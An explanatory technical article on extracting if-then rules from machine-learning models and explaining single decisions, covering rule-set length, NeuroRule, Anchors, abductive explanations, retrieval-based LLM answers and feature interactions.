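The combined descriptions are also very long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the autoencoders produce 2,048 internal features for each. At 100 rules per feature, that comes to about 29 million rules, which would cover only the attention heads of a model that is tiny by 2026 standards.

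## Why do faithful rule sets grow so long?

The 29 million rules for GPT-2 small are an extreme case, but rule sets get long for small models too. Sometimes the extraction method produces more rules than necessary. ECLAIRE used 87 rules for the XOR task, which needs only two. The answer is 1 if the first feature is above 0.5 and the second isn't, or the reverse. In other cases no method could produce a short, faithful rule set, because some behaviour that is easy to describe in words takes many if-then rules to state exactly.

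### Simple behaviour that takes many rules

Suppose a model raises an alarm when at least three of five readings are abnormal. An ordinary rule joins its conditions with "and", so it has to name particular readings, as in "if A, B and C are abnormal, alarm". Covering every way to choose three readings out of five takes $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ rules, and none can be dropped or shortened. Without the rule for A, B and C, the set would miss the case where only those three are abnormal. Shortened to "if A and B are abnormal, alarm", the rule would also raise the alarm when only those two are abnormal, which the model does not do. A decision tree is no shorter, since it needs ten leaves for "alarm" and another ten for "no alarm".

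Parity, which means whether a count is odd or even, is worse. XOR is parity with two features. A stairwell lamp with five switches might be on only when an odd number of them are up, which is true of 16 of the 32 possible settings. Each of the 16 needs its own rule with all five conditions, because flipping any one switch changes the result.

| Behaviour | Ordinary rules | Conditions in all | M-of-N rules |
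|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| At least 5 of 10 | 252 | 1,260 | 1 |
| An odd number of 5 | 16 | 80 | 3 |
| An odd number of 10 | 512 | 5,120 | 5 |

Much of the length therefore comes from the form of the rules. With M-of-N rules, parity of five features takes three lines: exactly one, exactly three, or all five. A model of a real machine is unlikely to depend on the parity of ten readings, but parity of two, or XOR, is common. For example, an alarm may sound when a valve is open without flow or closed with flow. A unit in a neural network can also easily represent "at least M of N", as in Towell and Shavlik's example.

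Rule sets can be shorter if they are allowed to be wrong sometimes. For "at least 3 of 5", four rules could raise the alarm when A and B, A and C, B and C, or D and E are abnormal. Any three abnormal readings include at least one of these pairs, so the rules never miss an alarm. They raise a false alarm only when one of the pairs is abnormal and the other three readings are normal. They agree with the model on 28 of the 32 combinations, with 8 conditions instead of 30.

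Yang and Tan (2020), in *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form*, work out how much allowing some errors shrinks a rule set for larger numbers of features. For "at least half of $n$ features", an exact rule set grows almost as fast as $2^n$, but an approximate one needs only about $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ rules for some constant $c$. The rule set for parity shrinks much less. If it may be wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of all feature combinations, $2^{(1-2\epsilon)n}$ rules are enough. For 20 features and 10% errors, that is 65,536 rules, compared with 524,288 for an exact set.

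Weighted sums cause a different problem. Take the oblique rule from earlier, with an alarm when half the temperature plus four times the vibration is above 70. Between 60 °C and 100 °C, the vibration that triggers the alarm falls steadily from 10 mm/s to 5 mm/s. On a chart of the two readings, the boundary is a sloping line. A rule with a separate limit for each reading covers a rectangle, so a rule set has to follow the slope in steps, like a staircase. If all readings in this range are equally likely, the best possible set of $k$ rules disagrees with the model on a share of

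$$\frac{1}{4k+2}$$

of them. One rule is wrong 17% of the time, five rules 4.5%, and 25 rules 1%. Halving the error takes about twice as many rules. With a third reading in the sum, the boundary is a sloping plane, and the number of rules for a given error grows to roughly the square.

Wurm lists as an open question whether such sloping conditions can be efficiently turned into conditions on single features. Wurm also proves that some networks have no exact rule set of any finite length. The proof concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero if their sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. A finite set of rules can fix the exact output of such a network for every input only if the output is the same everywhere. Otherwise, the output rises or falls within some region where the same rules apply throughout, and another network could give slightly different outputs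 there without breaking any of them. The proof relies on the output changing gradually, so it doesn't rule out exact rule sets for a yes-or-no alarm.

### Copying a model means copying its mistakes

A faithful rule set also has to describe the model's errors, which are often irregular. Suppose the pump model fails to raise the alarm between 91 °C and 93 °C because its training data had a gap there. The single alarm rule then becomes two rules. One covers temperatures above 80 °C and up to 91 °C, the other covers temperatures above 93 °C, and both require high vibration. Describing this one error raises the number of conditions from two to five.

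In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) calls the underlying conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network gets a test case wrong, rules that copy its answer lose accuracy, while rules that give the true answer lose fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, so both measures can reach 100% only if the network makes no errors.

Zhou found that an extraction method gave high fidelity but moderate accuracy under one setting, and high accuracy but moderate fidelity under another. Zhou proposes deciding what the rules are for. If the aim is a readable system that predicts well, fidelity doesn't matter, because the network is only a tool for finding that system. Accuracy doesn't matter when the aim is to understand the network, and rules more accurate than the network are even undesirable because they can't show how it works.

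Rules used to explain alarms should be judged by their fidelity to the model. But if a plant finds that its extracted rules are more accurate than the model, it should consider running the rules instead.

### NeuroRule: evolving short rule sets

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, tried to find out how short rule sets can get. Their system breeds rule sets in a process modelled on evolution:

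1. Train a network. Theirs has hidden layers of 32 and 16 units.
2. Replace the true answers in the training data with the network's outputs.
3. Keep a population of 100 rule sets and score each one by how often it gives the same output as the network.
4. Combine rule sets, for example by joining the top of one to the bottom of another. Also make random changes to limits, conditions, whole rules or the default, and discard any change that produces a contradiction such as "age below 20 and age above 30".
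5. Repeat for 200 generations.

Each case is classified by a weighted vote among the rules that apply to it, or by a default if none apply. Nothing in these steps favors short rule sets, so Kodavanti and colleagues also ran a version with a second goal of minimizing the total number of conditions. This version favors rule sets that no other rule set beats on both goals. At the end of each run, they picked the rule set with the highest accuracy on ordinary cases.

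They used three public medical datasets, on breast tumours, heart disease and diabetes, and report averages over ten runs. They trained the network only on ordinary cases, whose values all lie near the middle of the data, and kept unusual cases with extreme values for testing. They drew the line in three places, so that the ordinary cases made up 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. These are the results for the 80% split, where "long" rule sets come from the version without the brevity goal and "short" ones from the version with it:

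| | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions, long rule sets | 38.6 | 132.4 | 102.9 |
| Conditions, short rule sets | 1.5 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary cases: network accuracy | 100% | 88.8% | 74.9% |
| Ordinary cases: long rule sets | 94.7% | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| Ordinary cases: short rule sets | 94.7% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| Unusual cases: network accuracy | 75.9% | 77.7% | 69.2% |
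| Unusual cases: long rule sets | 90.9% | 82.9% | 70.0% |
| Unusual cases: short rule sets | 92.5% | 84.8% | 69.8% |

The brevity goal removed about 95% of the conditions, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Most of the conditions in the long rule sets were evidently useless for prediction. They remained because the search did not favor shorter rule sets, so this kind of length is avoidable.

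Kodavanti and colleagues go further, concluding that a few logical expressions can capture the network's behaviour "without significant information loss", and that the rules do better than the network on unusual cases because the rules have learned the underlying principles. But they don't report the rules' fidelity to the network, although their search maximizes it. Their accuracy figures compare the rules with the true answers.

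The table does set some limits on fidelity. On unusual breast tumours, the short rules are right in 92.5% of cases and the network in 75.9%, so the two must disagree on at least 16.6%. The network gets 24.1% of these tumours wrong, so the rules give the correct answer in more than two thirds of its errors. A clinician who wanted to know why the network had misjudged an unusual tumour would usually get rules that lead to the opposite diagnosis. On ordinary tumours the network makes no errors, so the rules' fidelity equals their accuracy, 94.7%. By Zhou's distinction, NeuroRule is good at using a network to find rules that predict well, but there is little evidence that the rules explain the network.

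In another experiment, they assumed that the original data were no longer available, so they generated random inputs and evolved rules to match the network on those, without the brevity goal. At the 80% split, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.5% on ordinary heart cases and from 90.9% to 86.7% on unusual breast tumours. They attribute the drop to the rules having to copy the network in regions where it had seen little data and was often wrong.

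It is also unclear how much the network helps keep the rules short. Kodavanti and colleagues write that NeuroRule's rule sets are consistently shorter than rule sets evolved directly from the true answers. With the brevity goal, this holds for all three datasets at the 80% split, but for only three of the six comparisons at the other splits. Some of the averages also seem to rest on fewer than ten runs, since the unrounded figure for breast cancer is 38.625, which can't be the average of ten whole numbers.

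The condition count is a weak measure of readability here as well. A single NeuroRule condition can multiply a feature by a coefficient, raise it to a power or compare it with another feature, so "0.8 times the radius squared is greater than the texture" counts as one condition, just as "age above 60" does. Kodavanti and colleagues cite research on human readers to justify the count, but they didn't test their own rules on people. Going from 132 conditions to 7 must make a rule set easier to read, but a reader may not notice the difference between 7 and 11.

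### Checking that a rule always holds

Even a short rule is hard to verify. Wurm proved that checking a rule for every input is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network is either on or off for a given input. For any one pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, and a computer can quickly determine whether any input both produces that pattern and breaks the rule. But there can be too many patterns to check one by one. A network with ten hidden units has at most 1,024, few enough to check easily. The networks in the NeuroRule experiments have 48 hidden units and up to about 280 trillion patterns. Many of those can't occur, and a good program can skip large groups of them, but no known shortcut works for every network.

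Wurm proves that the problem is this hard by translating logic puzzles into networks. Each network's output reaches 1 only if its puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could quickly check the rule "the output is always below 1" could also quickly show that a puzzle has no solution. M-of-N and oblique rules are in the same class of difficulty, so using them to shorten a rule set doesn't make its rules fundamentally harder to check.

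The rules also must not contradict each other, and they must determine an output for every input. "If temperature is 85 °C or lower, no alarm" and "if temperature is above 80 °C and vibration is above 7 mm/s, alarm" contradict each other at 83 °C and 8 mm/s. This is easy to spot with two rules, but Wurm shows that, in general, finding contradictions and finding inputs with no determined output are each at least as hard as checking a rule against a network.

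Rules are usually tested on a sample, which supports only a weaker claim. If a rule holds for 1,000 randomly chosen readings that meet its conditions, one can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than 0.3% of such readings. This figure applies only to readings taken in circumstances like those of the sample.

### How much the rules change between runs

Extraction involves chance, so running it again can produce different rules even if the model stays the same. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022; a different Zhou) measured this for two datasets on breast tumours in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*. They trained one random forest per dataset and left it unchanged. Then, 100 times, they generated 1,000 new artificial cases, labelled them with the forest, and grew a tree with at most three levels of splits. They counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features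 in the same places, even if the cut-off values differed.

The most common tree appeared in 44% of the runs on mammography data, but in only 11% on a dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Rule lists varied about as much. For mammography, the three most common lists appeared in 21%, 20% and 19% of the runs. One starts with whether the tumour has an irregular shape, and another with whether its margin is ill-defined and the patient is 60 or older. Two radiologists could therefore get different accounts of the same model only because each account was built from different random cases.

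The remedy is to generate more cases. Zhou and colleagues compare the best candidate with each rival and calculate how many cases it would take for the winner to stay the same in a repeat:

$$n > \frac{2 Z_\alpha^2\, \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two candidates' average errors in imitating the model, and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from case to case. $Z_\alpha$ depends on $\alpha$, the accepted risk of a different winner, which was 5%. Halving $d$ quadruples the number of cases needed to separate the candidates. With up to 100,000 cases, the most common tree appeared in 100% of the runs on the mammography data and 94% of those on the cell data.

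This makes the choice repeatable, but the second-best tree may still imitate the model almost as well. In the cell data, the candidate trees split on a nucleus's radius, perimeter or area, which nearly determine one another. An operator who sees only the chosen tree might conclude that radius matters and perimeter doesn't.

Longer rules make the problem worse because there are more of them to choose from. In an example from Bénard and colleagues, a dataset with 100 features and ten possible cutoffs for each allows about a thousand rules with one condition, a million with two and 10 billion with three. Picking the same few out of 10 billion every time is very difficult. SIRUS, which keeps only the rules that recur most often, almost never keeps one with three conditions.

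Small changes in the training data can also change the rules. Bénard and colleagues trained each method repeatedly, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and measured the share of rules that two of the resulting models had in common. Across 19 datasets, this ranged from 9% to 69% for RuleFit and from 55% to 87% for SIRUS. For the semiconductor line, SIRUS scored 72%, so four or five of its six rules stayed the same. These figures are generous because Bénard and colleagues restricted every method to the same ten limits per feature. Without that restriction, two models from most tree-based methods would have almost no rules in common.

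The number of rules can vary far more with methods that work through a network layer by layer. On the XOR task, DeepRED produced an average of 9,150 rules over five parts of the data, with a standard deviation of 16,010, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to the method, whereas earlier researchers had suspected that some retrained networks are harder to interpret than others. Decision trees are sensitive to small changes in the data, and the resulting differences grow as DeepRED's rules multiply from layer to layer. ECLAIRE's steadier results on the same task support this explanation.

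Retraining can still change what a model relies on. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that retraining the same language-processing network with a different random seed changed 40–60% of the most important units in its explanations. Those explanations were based on the network's attention to particular words, not on extracted rules, so the figure is only weak evidence of what might happen to a rule set.

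AI agents that look for rules also struggle with complex ones. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted a known rule in a language model and asked an agent to recover it. The agent found a single-condition rule, "year 2010 or earlier", in all five runs. It never fully recovered a small tree involving fuel economy, interior and horsepower, and nearly every one of the five runs reported a different structure. Three answers relied on interior and price and were 76% to 87% accurate, one relied on fuel economy alone and was 57% accurate, and one combined interior with two wrong features and was 47% accurate. The researchers now run every trial five times, discard the best and worst results, and average the other three.

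## How can a single decision be explained by a rule?

An operator facing an alarm needs the rule behind it. Looking that rule up in an extracted rule set is risky, because a rule set with high overall fidelity can still be wrong about a single case. Some methods therefore derive a rule for one decision directly from the trained model. The best known, Anchors, uses samples to estimate how reliably a short rule holds. Abductive explanations, which come from formal logic, hold without exception but are harder to compute and often longer.

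### Anchors: short rules that nearly always hold

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a rule that applies to the case at hand and has high precision:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\big]\ \ge\ \tau, \qquad A(x)=1$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the case and $A$ is the rule. $A(x)=1$ means that $x$ meets all the rule's conditions. $D(z\mid A)$ generates artificial cases $z$ that also meet them. The left side is the share of these cases for which the model gives the same output as for $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.95. If several rules meet this threshold, the method chooses the one with the largest coverage.

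For data in tables, the program keeps the features named in the rule and takes all the others from one random row of real data. For text, it replaces the words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. In the film review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". If both are present, the model almost always predicts a positive review, whatever the other words are.

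The search works like this:

1. Start with an empty rule, which covers every case.
2. Extend it by one condition that is true of the case at hand, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of each candidate by sampling. To save calls to the model, the program keeps a range of plausible values for each candidate and concentrates on close contests: it samples for a leading candidate and for the rival that could still turn out better. It stops when no rival can be more than 0.1 better.
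4. Keep the ten best candidates and extend each of them in the same way. With ten candidates, one unlucky choice doesn't ruin the search.
5. Record a candidate as an anchor once there is 95% confidence that its precision reaches $\tau$. Drop any candidate that covers less than the best anchor so far, because further conditions can only reduce its coverage.
6. When no candidates remain, return the anchor with the largest coverage.

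Suppose the pump model raises an alarm at 84 °C and 8 mm/s. In the 1,000 readings from earlier, the temperature is high in 100, the vibration is high in 120, and both are high in 20. The empty rule has a precision of 2%. To test "temperature above 80 °C", the program combines a high temperature with vibration values from random rows. Since 12% of those values are high, the estimated precision is 12%. The estimate for "vibration above 7 mm/s" is 10%, and the estimate for the two conditions together is 100%, so they form the anchor. However, the model raises an alarm in 20% of the real hot readings. The 12% estimate is too low because the program samples vibration independently of temperature, although the two tend to be high together.

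Rare alarms cause a bigger problem. Suppose the operator wants to know why the model did *not* raise an alarm at 82 °C and 6 mm/s. The model raises no alarm for 98% of readings, so the empty rule passes the threshold, and no rule has larger coverage. The definition therefore makes "no alarm, whatever the readings" the best explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their models for tabular data on balanced datasets, where this problem is unlikely to arise.

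An anchor took between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute, which may be too long when alarms come in quick succession. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

### What the user study measured

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions, then predicted its output for ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation and again after a second. They were told to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". For comparison, the students also saw explanations from LIME, an earlier method by Ribeiro and colleagues that gives each feature a positive or negative weight. These are the results after one explanation for two of the models, one predicting income and the other whether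 released prisoners would be arrested again:

| | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: no explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| Income: LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| Income: anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 13.0 |
| Rearrest: no explanation | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 |
| Rearrest: LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 |
| Rearrest: anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 |

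With an anchor, the students were fast and almost never wrong, but they answered far fewer cases. Multiplying the first two columns for the income model shows that they correctly predicted roughly 43% of all cases with an anchor, 44% with no explanation and 61% with LIME. The students mainly learned from the anchor when not to guess. That is still valuable to an operator, because a confident mistake can do much more harm than an "I don't know".

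The advantage was less consistent after a second explanation. On the income model, students with LIME were correct slightly more often than students with anchors (89.9% against 87.4%) and also answered more cases. On the rearrest model, students with anchors were correct much more often (95.8% against 72.9%). The study measured whether students could predict a model's output, not whether operators make better decisions.

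Anchors are least helpful for borderline predictions. In one example, the model gave a 57% probability that a man earned more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to his data would have reversed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation. A rule that long shows little except that the case is borderline. An operator would therefore get the longest rules for the alarms that most need checking.

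### Abductive explanations: rules without exceptions

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. It must also be minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any feature is removed from the set. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives a general definition, which for a model with discrete outputs comes to this:

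$$\forall x\in\mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in S}(x_i=v_i)\Big]\ \rightarrow\ \kappa(x)=\kappa(v)$$

$\mathbb{F}$ contains every possible input, $v$ is the case at hand, $\kappa$ is the model and $S$ is the set of features. In words, every input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $S$ gets the same output as $v$.

Suppose a model raises an alarm if at least two of three readings (temperature, vibration and oil pressure) are abnormal, and all three are. Abnormal temperature and vibration together guarantee the alarm, whatever the oil pressure is. Neither is enough alone, because the other two readings could be normal. {Temperature, vibration} is therefore an abductive explanation, as are {temperature, pressure} and {vibration, pressure}.

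This alarm has three equally valid explanations. An operator who sees only the first might conclude that the oil pressure is normal, when it is also abnormal.

The explanation a program finds depends on how it searches. A common method starts with all the features and tries to free them one at a time. If a solver, a program for logical or numerical proofs, can show that the output stays the same, the feature remains free; otherwise it goes back into the set. In the example, trying temperature first leads to {vibration, pressure}, and trying pressure first leads to {temperature, vibration}. Any one of the three readings can be freed alone, but no two can be freed together, so the program can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass.

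Explanations of the same decision can also differ in length. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which features 2 and 3 together guarantee the output, but so does feature 1 alone. Both sets are minimal, because removing any feature from either would break the guarantee, but only the set with feature 1 is as short as possible.

Even a decision tree can benefit from this kind of explanation. Suppose a tree for the three readings tests temperature first, and the temperature is normal while vibration and pressure are abnormal. The path to the alarm has three conditions, but the last two guarantee it on their own. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that supposedly interpretable models need formal explanations because their rules can contain any number of redundant conditions.

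The guarantee is narrow for continuous readings because the definition fixes exact values. It might establish that 84 °C and 8 mm/s always trigger the alarm, but it would not cover 85 °C. An anchor's conditions can be ranges, so they are easier to apply to the next reading.

### Shorter explanations with a small chance of error

A guarantee has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur in practice. If a feature can change the output in one combination out of a million, it may have to stay in the explanation. Explanations therefore often contain more than seven or so features, a common estimate of how many items people can hold in working memory.

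One remedy is to accept a small chance of error. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, require only that the output stays the same with a probability of at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr_x\big(\kappa(x)=c \mid x_S=v_S\big)=\frac{|\{x\in\mathbb{F}:\ \kappa(x)=c,\ x_S=v_S\}|}{|\{x\in\mathbb{F}:\ x_S=v_S\}|}\ \ge\ \delta$$

Here, $c$ is the output for the case at hand, and $x_S=v_S$ means that $x$ agrees with $v$ on the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of such inputs that get output $c$. Setting $\delta=1$ gives the full guarantee. In a small example from Izza and colleagues, a tree has three features and 32 possible inputs. Features 1 and 3 together guarantee the output. Of the 16 inputs with the same value for feature 3, 15 get that output, so feature 3 alone is enough at $\delta=0.93$.

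Anchors has to estimate precision from samples, but for a decision tree, a program can calculate this fraction exactly. For each path that ends in $c$, the program multiplies together the numbers of values that each feature can still take, then adds up these products.

Izza and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. Spambase, a collection of emails for training spam filters, had the largest improvement. In the 254 cases whose guaranteed explanation had more than seven features, the average size fell from 10 features to 5 at $\delta=0.95$, with an average precision of 95.9%, and to 3 at $\delta=0.90$. Over all the sampled emails, the average size fell from 7.4 features to 3.7 at $\delta=0.95$. A fast approximate version produced explanations of almost the same size in about a hundredth of a second.

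The improvement depends heavily on the data. On a soybean dataset, the average size of long explanations fell only from 8.6 to 8.5 features at $\delta=0.95$.

With a full guarantee, an operator can ignore every reading outside the explanation. At $\delta=0.95$, up to one in twenty combinations of the other readings leads to a different output, and the explanation doesn't show which. Adding detail can make an explanation less reliable. Suppose temperature and vibration are abnormal but oil pressure is normal. If the explanation includes only the abnormal temperature, three of the four combinations of the other readings (75%) give an alarm. Adding the normal pressure lowers this to 50%.

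These percentages also depend on an assumption about the inputs. Izza and colleagues treat features as independent and all their values as equally likely, which no plant would match. With the same model and rule, if vibration and pressure are independent and each abnormal only 10% of the time, an abnormal temperature leads to an alarm in 19% of cases rather than 75%. Anchors uses real data, so it comes closer to normal operation, but a precision estimated from quiet months may be badly wrong during an upset. A full guarantee avoids this problem because it has no exceptions under any distribution.

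### Can sampled rules be trusted, and can exact ones scale?

Logicians object that sampled rules are often wrong in cases they are supposed to cover. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation that fits both an approved and a declined loan application. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) describes how a single call to a solver can check such a rule against the whole input space and produce a counterexample if there is one. Most of the explanations it tested, from Anchors and similar methods, were incorrect by this standard.

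The standard is stricter than the definition of an anchor, which allows exceptions in 5% of sampled cases. But Ribeiro and colleagues also write that changes to the remaining features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that, if this is true, an anchor should pass as an abductive explanation. A counterexample that could never occur in the plant is harmless, so a failed check doesn't make an anchor useless. A counterexample is more worrying if it is a rare but possible emergency. An operator who sees the rule without its 95% threshold has no reason to expect exceptions.

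Two anchors can also contradict each other by applying to the same case but giving different outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on tabular data and found conflicts for every dataset and model, with the smallest share for random forests and the largest for logistic regression.

Izza and colleagues also ran Anchors on their decision trees. On spambase, with inputs drawn evenly from all possible values, its rules averaged 28 features and had a precision of 65%, far below the 95% target. It did much better on a dataset of chess endgames, where its rules averaged fewer than four features and had a precision of 97%. They also ran Anchors with the original training data but still measured precision as if all inputs were equally likely. Those results are less fair to Anchors because it wasn't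 using that distribution.

Marques-Silva disputes the usual objection to the logicians' exact methods, that they don't scale to large models, arguing that solvers often handle theoretically hard problems well in practice and that formal explanations for random forests have been faster to compute than sampled ones. Neural networks are harder, and De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that exact explanations had been difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of hidden units. Their program, FAVEX, needed 14 to 48 seconds per image for networks with 100 hidden units.

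The largest network tested with FAVEX has 17 million parameters and about 230,000 hidden units. FAVEX took an average of about 1.2 hours to explain the classification of a handwritten digit and 1.8 hours for a small colour photo, based on three images of each kind. An explanation for a digit contained about 457 of the image's 784 pixels, so a person could hardly read it as a rule.

Many of those pixels may not be necessary. For 207 of them, FAVEX showed that changing the pixel, along with pixels already freed or unresolved, could alter the output. It ran out of time on the other 249. De Palma and colleagues report the two groups separately so that a reader can concentrate on the first. Under the older definition, the program took about four hours per digit and couldn't confirm that any pixel was needed.

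The guarantee is also weaker than in the original definition, because it holds only if each remaining pixel changes by no more than a set amount. In the digit images, that amount is a quarter of the range from black to white.

Boumazouza and colleagues gain speed by replacing the exact check with a quick upper bound on how much the output could change. The bound can overestimate the change, so the explanation may contain unnecessary features, but its guarantee still holds. On a network that recognises traffic signs, their method produced explanations averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for an earlier exact method. They also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on small colour photos. Their guarantees, too, cover only small changes to the image.

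In 2026, exact explanations are practical for decision trees and small networks, probably including a model that takes input from a few dozen sensors. They take hours to compute for larger image networks and are far from feasible for language models with billions of parameters.

### Rules for answers based on retrieved documents

For some uses of language models, a rule can explain an answer without describing the network. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to a question, and the model answers with those documents in its input. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) treats each document as a feature that is either present or absent. With only a few documents, a program can try every combination and look for rules that always hold.

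A retention rule states that whenever certain documents are included, the answer has a given property, such as being correct. An omission rule states that whenever certain documents are left out, the answer has the property. The user chooses the property, and a second language model can judge whether each answer has it.

In an illustration from Rorseth and colleagues, doctors notice that a medical chatbot plays down the benefits of pulmonary rehabilitation for long COVID. The system retrieves five documents, D1 to D5. The shortest retention rule is that if D2 and D4 are both included, the answer contradicts the clinical evidence. Neither document guarantees this by itself, so testing each one separately could miss the problem. Database maintainers can use the rule to identify two documents to check.

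The search starts with all the documents and works down to smaller sets. If the full set gives an answer without the property, no retention rule can hold, and the search ends after one call to the model. If D1, D2 and D3 together fail, the program can skip every smaller set of them, because a rule must also hold for all larger sets. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations. In tests with GPT-5 Mini, the search needed about 250 calls for omission rules, 500 for retention rules and 750 for both, which Rorseth and colleagues expect to take a few minutes. Each extra document doubles the number of combinations, so they consider ten a reasonable limit unless the documents can be grouped.

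They also tested whether the rules match what the documents contain. They used 50 questions that each require facts from two documents, and added three irrelevant documents to each. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The search found nearly all the expected retention rules, but also many unexpected ones, because the models often answered correctly without the necessary documents. Some of the supposedly irrelevant documents contained useful clues. In other cases the models guessed despite their instructions, probably from what they had learned in training.

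The unexpected rules may still accurately describe what the models did. They show that an answer may not depend on the documents supplied with it, which a clinician who relies on those documents would want to know.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so even trying every combination once doesn't prove that a rule will always hold. Rorseth and colleagues repeated each prompt up to ten times and used the majority answer, which made little difference to the results. Each rule applies only to one question and one set of documents, so a new question or a newly retrieved document requires another search.

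## What are feature dependencies, and how are they measured?

In the chatbot example, documents D2 and D4 together guaranteed a bad answer, although neither did alone. Models of machines combine their inputs in similar ways, and a list of the most important features doesn't show these combinations. An operator may know that temperature and vibration both contributed to an alarm but not whether fixing one of them would help.

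### Three meanings of dependency

People who say that temperature and vibration "depend on each other" may mean any of three things. The two may be correlated, as in the 1,000 pump readings, where vibration is high in 20% of the readings with a high temperature and in 11% of the rest. The model may use the two jointly, so that the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. This is called a feature interaction. Or one may cause the other in the pump, for example if heat thins the lubricant and the bearing starts to shake.

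| Meaning | Where the evidence is | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Past readings | Check the sensors if one reading rises and the other, which usually follows, stays flat |
| Interaction | The model | Look at both readings before judging how much a change in one will alter the predicted risk |
| Causation | The pump | Treat the cause and expect the effect to go away |

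None of these implies another. A model can add up two correlated readings without letting them interact, and it can let two readings interact even if they are unrelated in the plant. A worn bearing may cause both the heat and the vibration, in which case cooling it would lower the predicted risk without repairing anything. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most methods that credit features for an output measure associations. These methods' results describe causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even less often.

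The measures below are all about interaction, but correlation affects many of them.

### Measuring an interaction between two features

The interaction is the second difference of the pump model's four predicted risks, which are 60% with both readings high, 15% with only a high temperature, 10% with only a high vibration and 5% with neither:

$$60 - 15 - 10 + 5 = 40 \text{ percentage points}$$

A high temperature adds 10 points to the risk when vibration is normal and 50 when vibration is high. The second difference is the gap between these two effects, 40 points. Comparing the effects of vibration gives the same gap, because high vibration adds 5 points to the risk for a cool pump and 45 for a hot one. If the two effects added up, the risk with both readings high would be 5 + 10 + 5 = 20%, but it is 60%, and the extra 40 points come from the combination.

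The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure risk. If the risk with both readings high were 30%, the second difference would be 10 percentage points. But a high temperature would triple the risk whether or not the pump vibrated, so there would be no interaction on a ratio scale. Many explanation programs use the logarithm of the odds, and the interactions they report can differ from those measured in percentage points.

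A rule with two conditions doesn't prove that its features interact. A second model might predict a 5% risk if neither reading is high, 35% for high temperature alone, 30% for high vibration alone and 60% for both. Its second difference is 60 − 35 − 30 + 5 = 0, so the two effects simply add. Yet "if temperature and vibration are both high, the risk is 60%" is true of both models. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), which introduced RuleFit, makes the same point about its own rules. A RuleFit model can contain an interaction only if some rule tests all the features involved, but such a rule doesn't guarantee one, because several of them can cancel each other out. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) adds that a rule with several features may just reflect the separate effects of correlated ones.

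### What Shapley values leave out

The most common way to credit features for a single output is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. The method starts from a reference case, here a pump with normal readings, and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change it causes in the output, averaged over all possible orders. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, give a formula that is equivalent, for feature $i$, to

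$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{\nu(A\cup\{i\})-\nu(A)}{\binom{n-1}{|A|}}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $\nu(A)$ is the model's output when only the features in $A$ have their actual values. The binomial coefficient is the number of sets of features that leave out $i$ and are the same size as $A$.

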